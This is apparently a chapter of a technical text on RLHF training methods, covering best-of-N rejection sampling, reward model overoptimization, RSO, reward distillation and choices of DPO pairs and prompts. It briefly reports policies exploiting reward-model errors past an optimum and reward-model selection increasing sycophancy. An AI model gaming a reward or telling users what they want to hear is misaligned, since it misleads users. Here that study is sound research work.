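The number of samples, $N$, alone determines how much selection changes a policy. Let a response's rank, $u$, be the share of the policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower. The rank of a single random sample is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $N$ samples ranks below $u$ only if all $N$ do, which has probability $u^N$. Differentiating gives the density of the best sample's rank, $N u^{N-1}$.

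That density is also the factor by which selection multiplies a response's probability. With 16 samples, the very best response becomes 16 times as likely, while a middling one ($u = 0.5$) becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The KL divergence from the sampling policy is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses:

$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\ln\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du = \ln N + (N-1)\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\ln u\,du = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

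The last step uses the fact that the remaining integral equals $-1/N$.

This derivation assumes that no two responses tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that in general the formula is an upper bound. If the policy already gives the top-scoring answer to a factual question half the time, selection can at most double that answer's probability, so the divergence can't exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, however many samples the developer draws. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same bound and extends the analysis to other measures of divergence.

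The formula does not depend on the reward, so a reward model with useless scores moves the policy just as far as a good one. The table also shows the average score of the best sample, in standard deviations above the policy's mean if scores are normally distributed, and the chance that one more sample would beat all the previous ones.

| Samples N | Divergence | Winner's average score | Chance that the next sample wins |
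|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1 in 5 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1 in 17 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 1 in 65 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.83 | 1 in 257 |

The first 16 samples raise the score by 1.77 standard deviations, and the next 48 add only 0.57. Each of $N+1$ samples is equally likely to be the best, so the newest one is the best with probability $1/(N+1)$, and its margin over the previous best tends to shrink as $N$ grows. These gains are in the reward model's score, and people may not agree that the highest-scoring response is better.

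Fine-tuning on the best responses builds the selection into the policy, so a user gets something like a best-of-16 response from a single sample. Selection also compounds over successive rounds. If the policy imitated its best responses perfectly and the reward model stayed the same, a second round of best-of-16 would be equivalent to best-of-256, and five rounds to choosing the best of about a million samples, with a divergence of 12.9. Real fine-tuning is less exact, but several modest rounds against one fixed reward model can still add up to extreme selection.

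### What training on winners leaves out

Fine-tuning only on winners discards both the losing responses and the size of the score gap. Training treats a response that won by 0.01 the same as one that won by 2, even though the first may have won by chance. When all 16 responses to a prompt are poor, the policy still trains on the least bad one. Statistical rejection sampling, described below, keeps pairs of responses instead of single winners.

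Selection is also limited to what the policy can already write. If a good response turns up once in 10,000 samples, 30 samples will almost never include one.

### Overoptimization

A policy can keep raising its score from the reward model after its responses have stopped getting better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments would have been too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the 100,000 response pairs it had labeled. They then optimized a policy against each small model, using best-of-N or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

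One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a reward model of 12 million parameters, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which the reward model scored at 0.23 and the gold model at 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado, with a score of 0.90 from the small reward model but a gold score of −0.34. Gold scores for single questions are erratic, and this one had recovered to 0.55 by 30,000 samples. On average over many questions, though, the gold score rises smoothly to a peak and then falls.

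Gao and colleagues fitted curves to these averages. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The constant $\alpha$ describes how fast the gold score climbs at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly overoptimization pulls it down. They chose the best-of-N curve using data up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

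The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Since $d$ is the square root of the divergence, the gain falls to zero at four times the peak's divergence. If the peak were at 64 samples, for example, the gain would vanish at roughly 900,000 samples. Developers who draw 10 to 30 samples once are unlikely to go that far, but repeated rounds against the same reward model could.

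The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and reaches zero at about 2.7 times that distance. PPO used far more divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, because many of its changes to the policy have nothing to do with reward. Its divergence figures therefore can't be compared directly with those in the best-of-N table. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the small reward model's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. In their setup, a KL penalty had no more effect than stopping training early, though they caution that this may depend on their settings.

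They suggest two main causes. Part of any high score is noise, so selecting high-scoring responses improves quality less than the scores indicate, which lowers $\alpha$. The decline after the peak probably comes from responses unlike anything in the training data. For instance, a reward model's bias toward long answers may do no harm among answers of ordinary length but produce misleading scores for longer ones.

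### How many comparisons the reward model needs

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. More comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance, and optimizing against them gained little.

Repeating the data did not help. A reward model at chance has a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.693. After one pass through 2,000 comparisons, the loss on held-out pairs was 0.686, and after four passes it was 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons, the same amount of training as those four passes, lowered it to 0.655. The gold score did not change with repetition but improved substantially with new comparisons.

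This limits how far a reward model can extend a small label set. Scoring more samples and prompts doesn't correct the errors the reward model learned from too few comparisons. Past the peak, extra selection exploits those errors and makes the policy worse. Raising the peak requires a better reward model, which for a given model size generally requires more comparisons.

The figure of 2,000 won't necessarily hold in other settings. It comes from GPT-3 models trained on broad instructions. The simulated annotator never contradicted itself, so people might have had to supply more labels, but newer base models may need fewer. Larger reward models did not pass the threshold noticeably earlier in this experiment, but Gao and colleagues say this contradicts other findings at OpenAI. They also found no clean formula for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the number of comparisons.

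Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose such a formula for the achievable gain. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the gain in gold score grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\;K)}.$$

Their theory treats each possible response as having an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy that stays within divergence $K$ can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For best-of-16, this limit is 1.92 standard deviations, slightly above the 1.77 that a perfect reward model would achieve. The number of labels also limits the gain. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and only a share $p$ of these are relevant to a given prompt. The policy can do no better than pick the best of the relevant responses, so it gains at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$.

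The independence assumption is strong because it implies that a label gives no information about responses no one compared, while developers train reward models because they expect them to generalize. In the theory, $p$ is only a crude substitute for generalization. The formula is more convincing as a description of the experiments, which used real reward models.

For those experiments, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 labels from a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. They then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The square root of $\ln M$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score when labels were error-free and about 95% to 96% when a third of them were flipped. For the smallest reward model, a plain $\ln M$ fitted about equally well.

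Either way, the curve is very flat. According to the fitted form, about half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes from the first 10,000, so a team with few labels loses less than you would expect from the raw counts.

The theory also implies that the divergence $K$ should grow in step with $\ln M$. Since best-of-N has a divergence of about $\ln N - 1$, the number of samples should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. A team with a tenth of the comparisons would stop at about a tenth as many samples.

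There is reason for caution because Aouad and colleagues collected 300 comparisons per prompt, so their smallest dataset covers only two prompts. Spreading those 600 comparisons over 600 prompts might give a different result. The researchers also didn't use human labels, and they selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy instead of training one.

### Fresh labels and more cautious reward models

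Retraining the reward model between rounds, as Meta did, reduces overoptimization. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with simulated labels, adding comparisons for 1,000 prompts each time. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once PPO had moved the policy far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at similar distances, although some overoptimization remained. Most of their methods improved little after the third round.

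Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Part of the advantage came from volume, since the pooled dataset was four times as large as the newest batch by the fourth round. When Wolf and colleagues kept the size fixed, a mixture of old and new comparisons did only slightly better than the newest ones alone.

Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice, while policies that continued from an overoptimized version had trouble recovering. This fits Meta's practice of starting each new RLHF version from the base model. The experiments used very small models (410 million parameters for the policy and 70 or 160 million for the reward models), so the exact number of useful rounds may differ for larger models.

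A team that can't collect fresh labels can try to make its reward model more cautious. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, repeatedly pick the best of several samples according to the current reward model, then train it to score those picks lower relative to ordinary responses while still fitting the original human comparisons, with no new labels. High scores that the comparisons don't support therefore tend to fall. On a dataset of forum post summaries, best-of-N selection beat human-written summaries 39.2% of the time with the adjusted model, compared with 32.0% with the ordinary one.

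### Current use of rejection sampling

Developers still use rejection sampling, but they no longer always select responses with a learned reward model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes nearly the same step as in Llama 2, with a reward model choosing among samples for prompts that annotators wrote. Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods in preference training, which makes it hard to tell how many developers rely on it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) calls selection with a reward model a common part of modern training pipelines. In its tests, fine-tuning on the responses that a public reward model scored highest reduced some kinds of misbehavior but consistently increased sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

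Two September 2026 papers on training AI agents use automatic checks instead of a reward model. *WHALE* (2026) samples several attempts at each task and fine-tunes on every attempt that a verifier accepts. *WEFT* (2026) applies the check to individual steps. When a step fails, the system restores the earlier state and retries only that step.

A verifier of this kind needs no human comparisons, and the policy can't exploit errors in a learned score, although it may still exploit gaps in the check itself. But verifiers work only where a program can test the result. Whether an explanation is clear or a summary is useful depends on human preference, so for these tasks a developer with few labels still needs a reward model or some other judge to choose among the samples.

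## Statistical rejection sampling: building new preference pairs from scored responses

Fine-tuning on the best of many samples discards the losing responses. DPO needs both a winner and a loser, and a reward model can identify both. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) proposed such a method, called RSO, in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*. They train a reward model on the human pairs and use it to select responses that an optimal policy might have produced. They then rank those responses to form new pairs, and train on these pairs instead of the human ones.

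### Pairs from other policies

DPO estimates the optimal policy, which best balances high reward against staying close to the reference policy, but the labeled pairs it trains on usually come from a mixture of other models. With a limited dataset, the estimate is accurate only for responses like those in the data, even though DPO's formula for the probability that one response beats another holds for any two responses. If the optimal policy would write short, clear summaries and the labeled pairs compare rambling ones, much of the training teaches distinctions between responses that the trained policy will rarely produce.

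Liu and colleagues therefore argue that the pairs should come from the optimal policy. This sounds circular, since training is supposed to find that policy, and basic DPO has no separate reward model to approximate it in advance.

An earlier method from Google had already replaced the human pairs with new ones, but it sampled them from the starting policy. In the sample-and-rank variant described by Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, the supervised model (the policy after ordinary fine-tuning on good examples) writes eight summaries of each Reddit post. A ranking model, trained on 64,000 human comparisons, reads two summaries at a time and runs a knockout tournament. Each match eliminates one summary and produces one pair, so eight summaries make seven pairs. For 117,000 training posts, that comes to about 820,000 pairs. The loss for each pair is

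$$\max\big(0,\;\delta - \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) + \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big),$$

which falls to zero once the winner's log-probability exceeds the loser's by the margin $\delta$. A second term keeps the policy close to the supervised model.

The benefit over training directly on the human pairs was small. The ranking model ranked the policy's summaries above the reference summaries 86.2% of the time with sample-and-rank and 82.9% with the human pairs. This comparison favors sample-and-rank, because the same model had ranked its training pairs. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the ranking model with a reward model that scores one summary at a time, sample-and-rank reached only 82.4%. But when they trained on the human pairs, the summaries kept getting longer and never stabilized in length, so they needed the ranking model to choose a checkpoint.

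### The acceptance rule

As in the derivation of DPO, the optimal policy $\pi_r$ for a reward model $r$ is the supervised model $\pi_{\text{sft}}$ with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$. RSO samples from this policy without training it. It relies on rejection sampling in the statistician's sense, a standard way to draw from a difficult distribution by drawing from an easier one and discarding some of the draws. (Llama 2's "rejection sampling" just keeps the best of N.)

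The supervised model writes a response, and the algorithm keeps it with a probability proportional to $\pi_r/\pi_{\text{sft}}$, which is how much more often the optimal policy would write it. Dividing by the largest value of this ratio ensures that no probability exceeds 1, and it also cancels $Z(x)$:

$$P(\text{accept } y) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\Big).$$

The probability of drawing a response and then keeping it is $\pi_{\text{sft}}$ times the acceptance probability, and this product is proportional to $\pi_r$. The accepted responses therefore have the same distribution as samples from the optimal policy.

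Suppose four responses have rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their acceptance probabilities depend on $\beta$ as follows.

| Reward | β = 0.05 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | about 0 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| 0 | about 0 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| −1 | about 0 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the algorithm accepts only the top response, which is best-of-N selection. When $\beta$ is very large, it accepts almost everything, so the result is an ordinary sample from the supervised model. A developer who trusts the reward model should choose a small $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$, the algorithm still keeps a response that scores 1 below the best about one time in seven, which gives some protection against a mistaken score.

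Liu and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt and kept eight. Their reward model was also a ranking model, so they compared each response with one randomly chosen baseline response and used the log-odds of winning as its reward. They set $r_{\max}$ to the highest reward among the 64 samples. After each pass, the algorithm removes the accepted responses and recalculates the maximum, so it always accepts at least one more on the next pass. In the example above, once the response with reward 2 is removed, the one with reward 1 has the highest reward and is certain to be accepted. With $\beta$ near zero, the procedure picks the eight responses with the highest rewards.

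The accepted responses only approximate samples from the optimal policy, because the proof of an exact match assumes unlimited candidates. That policy is also optimal only according to the learned reward, so any errors in the reward model affect which responses are accepted.

The eight accepted responses form four random pairs, and the ranking model picks the winner of each. On the summarization task, 93,000 human comparisons led to about 7.5 million scored summaries and 468,000 new pairs. Sampling and ranking took less than 10% of the total training time, since both steps happen only once and can run in parallel.

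### Three sources of pairs

The experiments covered Reddit summarization and the helpfulness part of an Anthropic dialogue dataset. The policy had 770 million parameters and the ranking model 11 billion. Liu and colleagues trained the policy on the human pairs, on ranked pairs from the supervised model, or on ranked pairs from rejection sampling. The table shows the results with the DPO loss.

| Task and source of pairs | Ranking model | Gold reward model | PaLM 2-L | Raters' first choice |
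|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, human pairs | 84.4% | 76.1% | 67.7% | 21% |
| Summaries, supervised model | 88.6% | 78.1% | 69.0% | 10% |
| Summaries, rejection sampling | 92.4% | 82.2% | 71.9% | 48% |
| Dialogue, human pairs | 51.6% | 36.1% | 24.0% | 15% |
| Dialogue, supervised model | 85.1% | 58.7% | 39.6% | 22% |
| Dialogue, rejection sampling | 86.9% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 31% |

The first three columns are win rates against the reference responses in each dataset. The last column is the share of cases where human raters chose a policy's response as the best of the three, with three raters per case.

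The ranking model's figures are the least trustworthy, because it was used to label the new pairs and to choose which checkpoint of each policy to keep. The gold reward model is a separate network, but it was trained on the same human comparisons, so it may share some of the ranking model's biases. The human raters are more independent, as is PaLM 2-L, a large language model from Google that was prompted with a few written examples to judge responses.

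By PaLM 2-L's judgment, replacing the human pairs with ranked samples produced nearly all of the gain in dialogue (15.6 points), and rejection sampling added only 1.4. For summaries, the switch to ranked samples added 1.3 points and rejection sampling added 2.8. The raters preferred summaries from the human-pair condition to those from the supervised-model condition and rated their quality slightly higher, at 3.84 against 3.74 out of 5, so new pairs are evidently not always an improvement. Rejection sampling came first with the raters on both tasks.

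Training on the losing responses also helped. When the researchers fine-tuned the policy only on the best sample for each prompt, PaLM 2-L rated the policy's responses better than the references 53.8% of the time for summaries and 25.0% for dialogue, compared with 71.9% and 41.0% when the policy was trained on rejection-sampled pairs.

However, the human-pair condition differs from the two sampled conditions in more than the source of its responses. It uses only prompts with human comparisons, while the sampled conditions take their prompts from the supervised training set, and the number of pairs also differs. The two sampled conditions can be compared more directly because they share the same prompts, loss and number of pairs per prompt.

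### The size of the reward model

The ranking model was 14 times as large as the policy, which could explain part of the gain. A larger model learns more about language from pretraining, and the policy picks up some of that by training on its labels. DPO on the human pairs alone would not provide this benefit, but the benefit would come from using a larger model rather than from rejection sampling.

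Liu and colleagues offer a different explanation, that a model can learn to compare two responses more easily than it can learn to write a good one. This would make an explicit reward model useful even at equal size. They repeated the main comparison with an 11-billion-parameter policy, as large as the ranking model. PaLM 2-L's win rates were:

| Source of pairs | Summaries, 770M policy | Summaries, 11B policy | Dialogue, 770M policy | Dialogue, 11B policy |
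|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 67.7% | 85.0% | 24.0% | 52.8% |
| Supervised model | 69.0% | 85.7% | 39.6% | 66.8% |
| Rejection sampling | 71.9% | 86.0% | 41.0% | 70.3% |

For summaries, the advantage of rejection sampling over the human pairs shrank from 4.1 points to 1.0. The larger reward model may account for most of the original gain, although a policy that already wins 85% of the time has less room to improve. In dialogue, the advantage barely changed, from 17.0 points to 17.5, so the reward model's size can't be the main explanation there.

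One published example suggests what went wrong with the human pairs in dialogue. When a user asked for the fastest way to send a letter, the small policy trained on those pairs repeatedly suggested asking the post office for a tracking number. The policy trained with RSO recommended a mail service. A single example proves little, but pairs written by other models may never penalize repetitive text, because those models don't repeat themselves.

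### Random pairs, tournaments and extremes

Rejection sampling raises the average quality of the responses before anyone pairs them. A tournament can have a similar effect, because good responses keep winning and appear in more pairs. On the summarization task, Liu and colleagues tried both:

| Responses | Pairing | Pairs per prompt | PaLM 2-L win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 from the supervised model | Random | 4 | 68.5% |
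| 8 from the supervised model | Tournament | 7 | 68.6% |
| 64 from the supervised model | Random | 32 | 68.8% |
| 64 from the supervised model | Tournament | 63 | 71.1% |
| 8 accepted out of 64 | Random | 4 | 71.9% |
| 8 accepted out of 64 | Tournament | 7 | 71.7% |

Adding more random pairs hardly helped. A tournament among all 64 responses came within a point of RSO, though it used far more pairs. Most of RSO's benefit therefore seems to come from concentrating on high-scoring responses, and the exact acceptance rule is only one way to do that. The value of $\beta$ had some effect, and 0.5 worked better than 0, 0.05 or 5 according to the ranking model. In theory, the DPO loss should use the same constant, but 0.05 worked best there, so the method's success doesn't confirm the theory in detail.

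Many developers take the simpler approach of pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes sampling four responses per prompt and scoring them with a large language model. For helpfulness data, the developers kept a pair only if the best response scored above 6 and led the worst by at least 2 points. They also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to avoid biasing the policy toward a particular length. *RS-DPO* (2024) also selects pairs by the reward gap between sampled responses, and presents this as a less resource-intensive alternative to RSO's acceptance step and tournament. *Ada-RS* (2026) accepts or rejects whole pairs to train a policy that is learning when to reason at length before answering.

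Choosing the very worst response as the loser can backfire when there are many samples, because the lowest-scoring responses are often broken in obvious ways, and a policy that already avoids them learns little from these pairs. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) compares 21 datasets built from different combinations of winners and losers, and finds that the loser should score about two standard deviations below the average for its prompt. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of 16 samples is on average 1.77 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 256 is 2.83 below. A developer with a few dozen samples can therefore use the worst one, but one with hundreds should pick a less extreme loser.

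More elaborate selection isn't always worth the effort. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) fixes the prompts, starting policy and labeling budget in online DPO and varies only the judge and the method of choosing pairs. Random choice was a strong baseline.

### Training on the size of the reward gap

All of these methods still discard the size of the score gap once they have picked a winner and a loser. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, keep the scores. For any two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, they train the policy so that the difference between its implicit rewards matches the difference between the reward model's scores:

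$$\Big(\big[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big] - \big[\hat r_\theta(x,y_1) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2.$$

The implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ is the same as in DPO. The order of the responses doesn't matter, and the loss needs no human label for the pair.

This also fixes a weakness of DPO. A human label shows only which response won, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the implicit rewards move further apart. Fisch and colleagues prove that if no response appears in more than one pair and the policy is flexible enough, the loss has no finite optimum. The loss can approach its minimum even as the preferred responses become extremely unlikely, as long as the rejected ones become even less likely. The probability then goes to text that appears in no pair. A reward model sets a finite target instead. If it predicts that 80% of people would choose the first response, the target is an implicit reward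 difference of about 1.4.

The researchers also prove that, with sufficiently diverse unlabeled data, minimizing this loss gives the same policy as online RLHF. If the two differences match for every possible pair, the implicit reward equals the reward model's score up to a constant for each prompt. The policy must then be the reference policy reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, which is the exact solution of the RLHF objective. "Sufficiently diverse" means that every prompt and every possible pair of responses must have some chance of appearing in the data. No real dataset comes close to meeting this strong condition, so the equivalence is only a guide to what happens as unlabeled data grows. The equivalence also holds when the reward model is wrong, in which case the policy optimizes the wrong reward.

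Fisch and colleagues trained the reward model and the policy on the same pairs, so their experiments did not test the benefit of extra unlabeled data. They used 30,000 pairs of summaries labeled by an oracle reward model and varied how often the longer summary won, from 20% to 80% of pairs. Distillation clearly beat DPO when the longer summary won half the time or less, contrary to the oracle's general tendency to favor longer summaries. In this range, an ensemble of five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length bias, generally did best. A single reward model did best when longer summaries won more than 60% of the time.

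Unlike in the main RSO experiment, the reward models and policies all started from the same small language model, so a larger reward model can't explain the result. But on an ordinary helpfulness dataset without an added bias, distillation from a single reward model tied with DPO, each winning 48.2% of comparisons. The ensemble won 49.7% and lost 46.9%. Distillation seems to help mainly when the labels are skewed, and a team with clean human comparisons would likely gain little from it unless it also adds new data.

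### Whether the winner or the loser matters more

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which the quality of the winners mattered much more than that of the losers. The researchers took about 41,600 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and used a public 27-billion-parameter reward model to rank five responses to each prompt. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on different pairs of these responses. The scores below are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic chat benchmark. The policy scored 12.7 before DPO.

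| Winner | Loser | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |

Changing the winning response in a pair moved the score by up to 10.7 points, while changing the losing response moved it by at most 2.9. A wide quality gap between the two helped a little. With the same winners, using losers that were closer or further in quality changed the score by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. This suggests that best-against-worst pairs work mostly because they contain the best response. Pan and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Khaki and colleagues, which found that pairing the best response with a random one did about as well as pairing it with the worst.

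They also show mathematically that if the winners are fixed and the losers come from the current policy, DPO is nearly the same as supervised fine-tuning on the winners, at least for small $\beta$. In a test on UltraFeedback, this form of DPO scored 37.6 and supervised fine-tuning scored 35.8.

This seems hard to reconcile with the RSO experiments, in which fine-tuning on the best samples did far worse than training on pairs. The results probably differ because the winners came from different sources. Pan and colleagues took them from public datasets and other models, so many were probably better than anything the policy would have written, and copying them was useful. In RSO, the winners are the policy's own samples, so imitating them teaches it little that it can't already do, and much of the information is in how they differ from the losers.

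*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) supports this reading. It finds that preference training can improve a model even when the winning responses are weak, because the model learns from the difference between the two responses. A team that generates new pairs from its own policy therefore has good reason to keep the losers. But if it can get better winners from elsewhere, those will probably help more than choosing the losers more carefully.

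## Scoring responses to prompts that no human has judged

The RSO experiments changed both the responses and the prompts. Li, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, tested these changes separately. On artificial problems, new responses to the labeled prompts always helped, while new prompts helped a lot in one case and slightly in the others. Language models have gained from new prompts mainly when the prompts suited both the task and the reward model.

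### Three methods with the same labels

The artificial problems are contextual bandits, in which a policy sees a situation, picks one action and receives a reward. The situation stands for a prompt and the action for a response. A known formula sets the true reward, so Li and colleagues could measure how far each policy fell short of the best possible one. They compared three methods:

- DPO trains on the labeled pairs alone.
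- Reward-model-based policy optimization (RMB-PO) trains a reward model on the same pairs, then trains the policy to get high scores for its own responses to the labeled prompts.
- RMB-PO+ trains the policy in the same way, but on a larger set of prompts without labels.

In the simpler problem, a prompt is a number $s$ between 0 and 1, and the policy chooses among four responses, numbered $a = 0$ to $3$. The true reward is

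$$r(s,a) = (a+1)\cos(\pi s) + \frac{2}{a+1}\sin(\pi s).$$

Response 3 is best when $s$ is below about 0.35, and response 0 is best above that. The reward model has the right formula and only needs to estimate its two weights, 1 and 2, from 20 simulated comparisons. The policy uses the same sine and cosine features as the reward model in one version of the problem, and swaps sine and cosine in the other.

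The harder problem has prompts made of 50 numbers, ten possible responses, and a fixed neural network that sets the true reward. The reward model and the policy are separate neural networks, and there are 50 comparisons.

The table shows how much less average reward each policy received than the best policy, so lower is better. RMB-PO+ had ten new prompts for every label. Each figure is the average of ten runs, leaving out the best and the worst.

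| Problem | Labels | DPO | RMB-PO | RMB-PO+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, same features | 20 | 0.087 | 0.069 | 0.065 |
| Linear, different features | 20 | 0.487 | 0.283 | 0.269 |
| Neural network | 50 | 0.435 | 0.323 | 0.186 |

Choosing responses at random in the linear problem would lose about 1.20. DPO removed about 60% of that loss with different features, and RMB-PO removed about 76%.

New responses to the labeled prompts produced nearly all of the improvement over DPO in that version (0.204 out of 0.219). In the neural problem, however, new prompts produced over half of the improvement (0.138 out of 0.250). The first 100 new prompts cut the loss from 0.323 to 0.197, but another 400 cut it only to 0.186.

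### Why new prompts can help

Li and colleagues explain the ranking by three sources of error. Ideally, a policy would maximize its average true reward over all prompts and all of its possible responses. In practice, the reward model's scores are wrong by up to some amount $\varepsilon_r$, a limited sample of prompts adds an error of up to $\varepsilon_s$, and a limited sample of responses to each prompt adds up to $\varepsilon_a$. These errors can make the best policy look worse than it is and the chosen policy look better, so each one counts twice. Without a KL penalty, the reward lost is at most

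$$2\varepsilon_r + 2\varepsilon_s + 2\varepsilon_a$$

for a method that trains only on the labeled responses. RMB-PO removes the last term because the policy can generate as many responses as it needs. RMB-PO+ also shrinks $\varepsilon_s$. Neither method reduces $\varepsilon_r$, which depends on the human labels.

These are upper limits on the loss, so they don't prove that RMB-PO+ will always do best. They suggest diminishing returns from adding prompts, since the error from sampling prompts becomes small while the reward model's error remains. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove a related result for linear reward models. If the training data covers the relevant features, their bound on the policy's generalization error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ training examples, so halving the bound takes four times as many examples.

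The first row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks because DPO, RMB-PO and RMB-PO+ all have the same exact solution there. When the policy and the reward model share the same linear features and the reference policy is uniform, DPO's loss is the reward model's loss with every weight multiplied by $\beta$. DPO's loss is therefore lowest at the reward model's weights divided by $\beta$, which give the best policy for the learned reward on every prompt, labeled or not. The small differences in that row probably come from incomplete training. New prompts can help more when the policy generalizes differently from the reward model, as in the other two rows.

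### A worked example

Suppose every prompt has a number $x$ for how much detail the user wants, from −1 for a single line to 1 for a full explanation. The policy can give a short answer or a long one, and the true reward of the long answer minus that of the short answer is $2x$. All the labeled prompts have $x = 1$, and people prefer the long answer 88% of the time.

The reward model predicts a reward difference of $wx$. It fits the labels with $w = 2$, which happens to be right for every prompt.

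The policy is more flexible. Its log-odds of giving the long answer are $b + cx$, with $b$ and $c$ starting at zero. With $\beta = 1$, the labeled pairs require $b + c = 2$. At $x = 1$ the two parameters have identical effects, so training raises them equally and stops at $b = c = 1$. The policy has therefore partly learned to write long answers regardless of $x$. More responses to the same prompts wouldn't change this, because the policy is already optimal at $x = 1$.

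We now add unlabeled prompts with $x = -1$. The reward model scores the short answer 2 points higher, so the policy must also satisfy $b - c = -2$. The solution is $b = 0$ and $c = 2$, which is correct everywhere.

| Detail wanted, x | Long answers, best policy | Long answers, labeled pairs only | Long answers, after adding prompts at x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 50% |
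| −0.5 | 27% | 62% | 27% |
| −1 | 12% | 50% | 12% |

Further prompts at $x = -0.5$ would add nothing, because the policy already behaves correctly there.

The reward model helps in this example because it generalizes better than the policy. If the reward model also had a constant term that favored long answers, it would learn the same mistake from the same labels. It would score the two answers equally at $x = -1$, and training on those prompts would leave the policy unchanged.

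### Matching the prompts to the task

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested new prompts on Tülu 2, an open language model with 13 billion parameters. They trained reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters, either on UltraFeedback, whose preference labels are synthetic, or on a mixture of preference datasets. They then ran PPO with each reward model on 20,000 prompts from one of three sources: UltraFeedback, math questions from various datasets, or the training questions of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems.

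The GSM8K prompts worked well with both of the larger reward models. The best resulting policy solved 62% of the test problems, up from 46% before PPO, even though its feedback came from a reward model and not from checking the answers. The closely matched prompts can't account for all 16 points of that gain, because PPO reached 58% with 60,908 UltraFeedback prompts and the larger UltraFeedback reward model.

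The new prompts did not help when the reward model was weaker. With the smaller UltraFeedback reward model, the policy did worse on both sets of math prompts than on UltraFeedback prompts. The larger UltraFeedback model and the smaller mixture model also gave poor results on the varied math questions.

Ivison and colleagues then tried to improve the policy's general performance by mixing math and coding prompts into UltraFeedback, keeping the total at 60,908 prompts. The overall score is the average across 11 benchmarks.

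| Reward model | Overall, UltraFeedback prompts | Overall, mixed prompts | GSM8K, UltraFeedback prompts | GSM8K, mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 62.2 | 61.9 | 53.0 | 54.5 |
| 13B, mixture | 61.6 | 60.9 | 51.0 | 50.5 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 62.8 | 62.4 | 58.0 | 56.5 |
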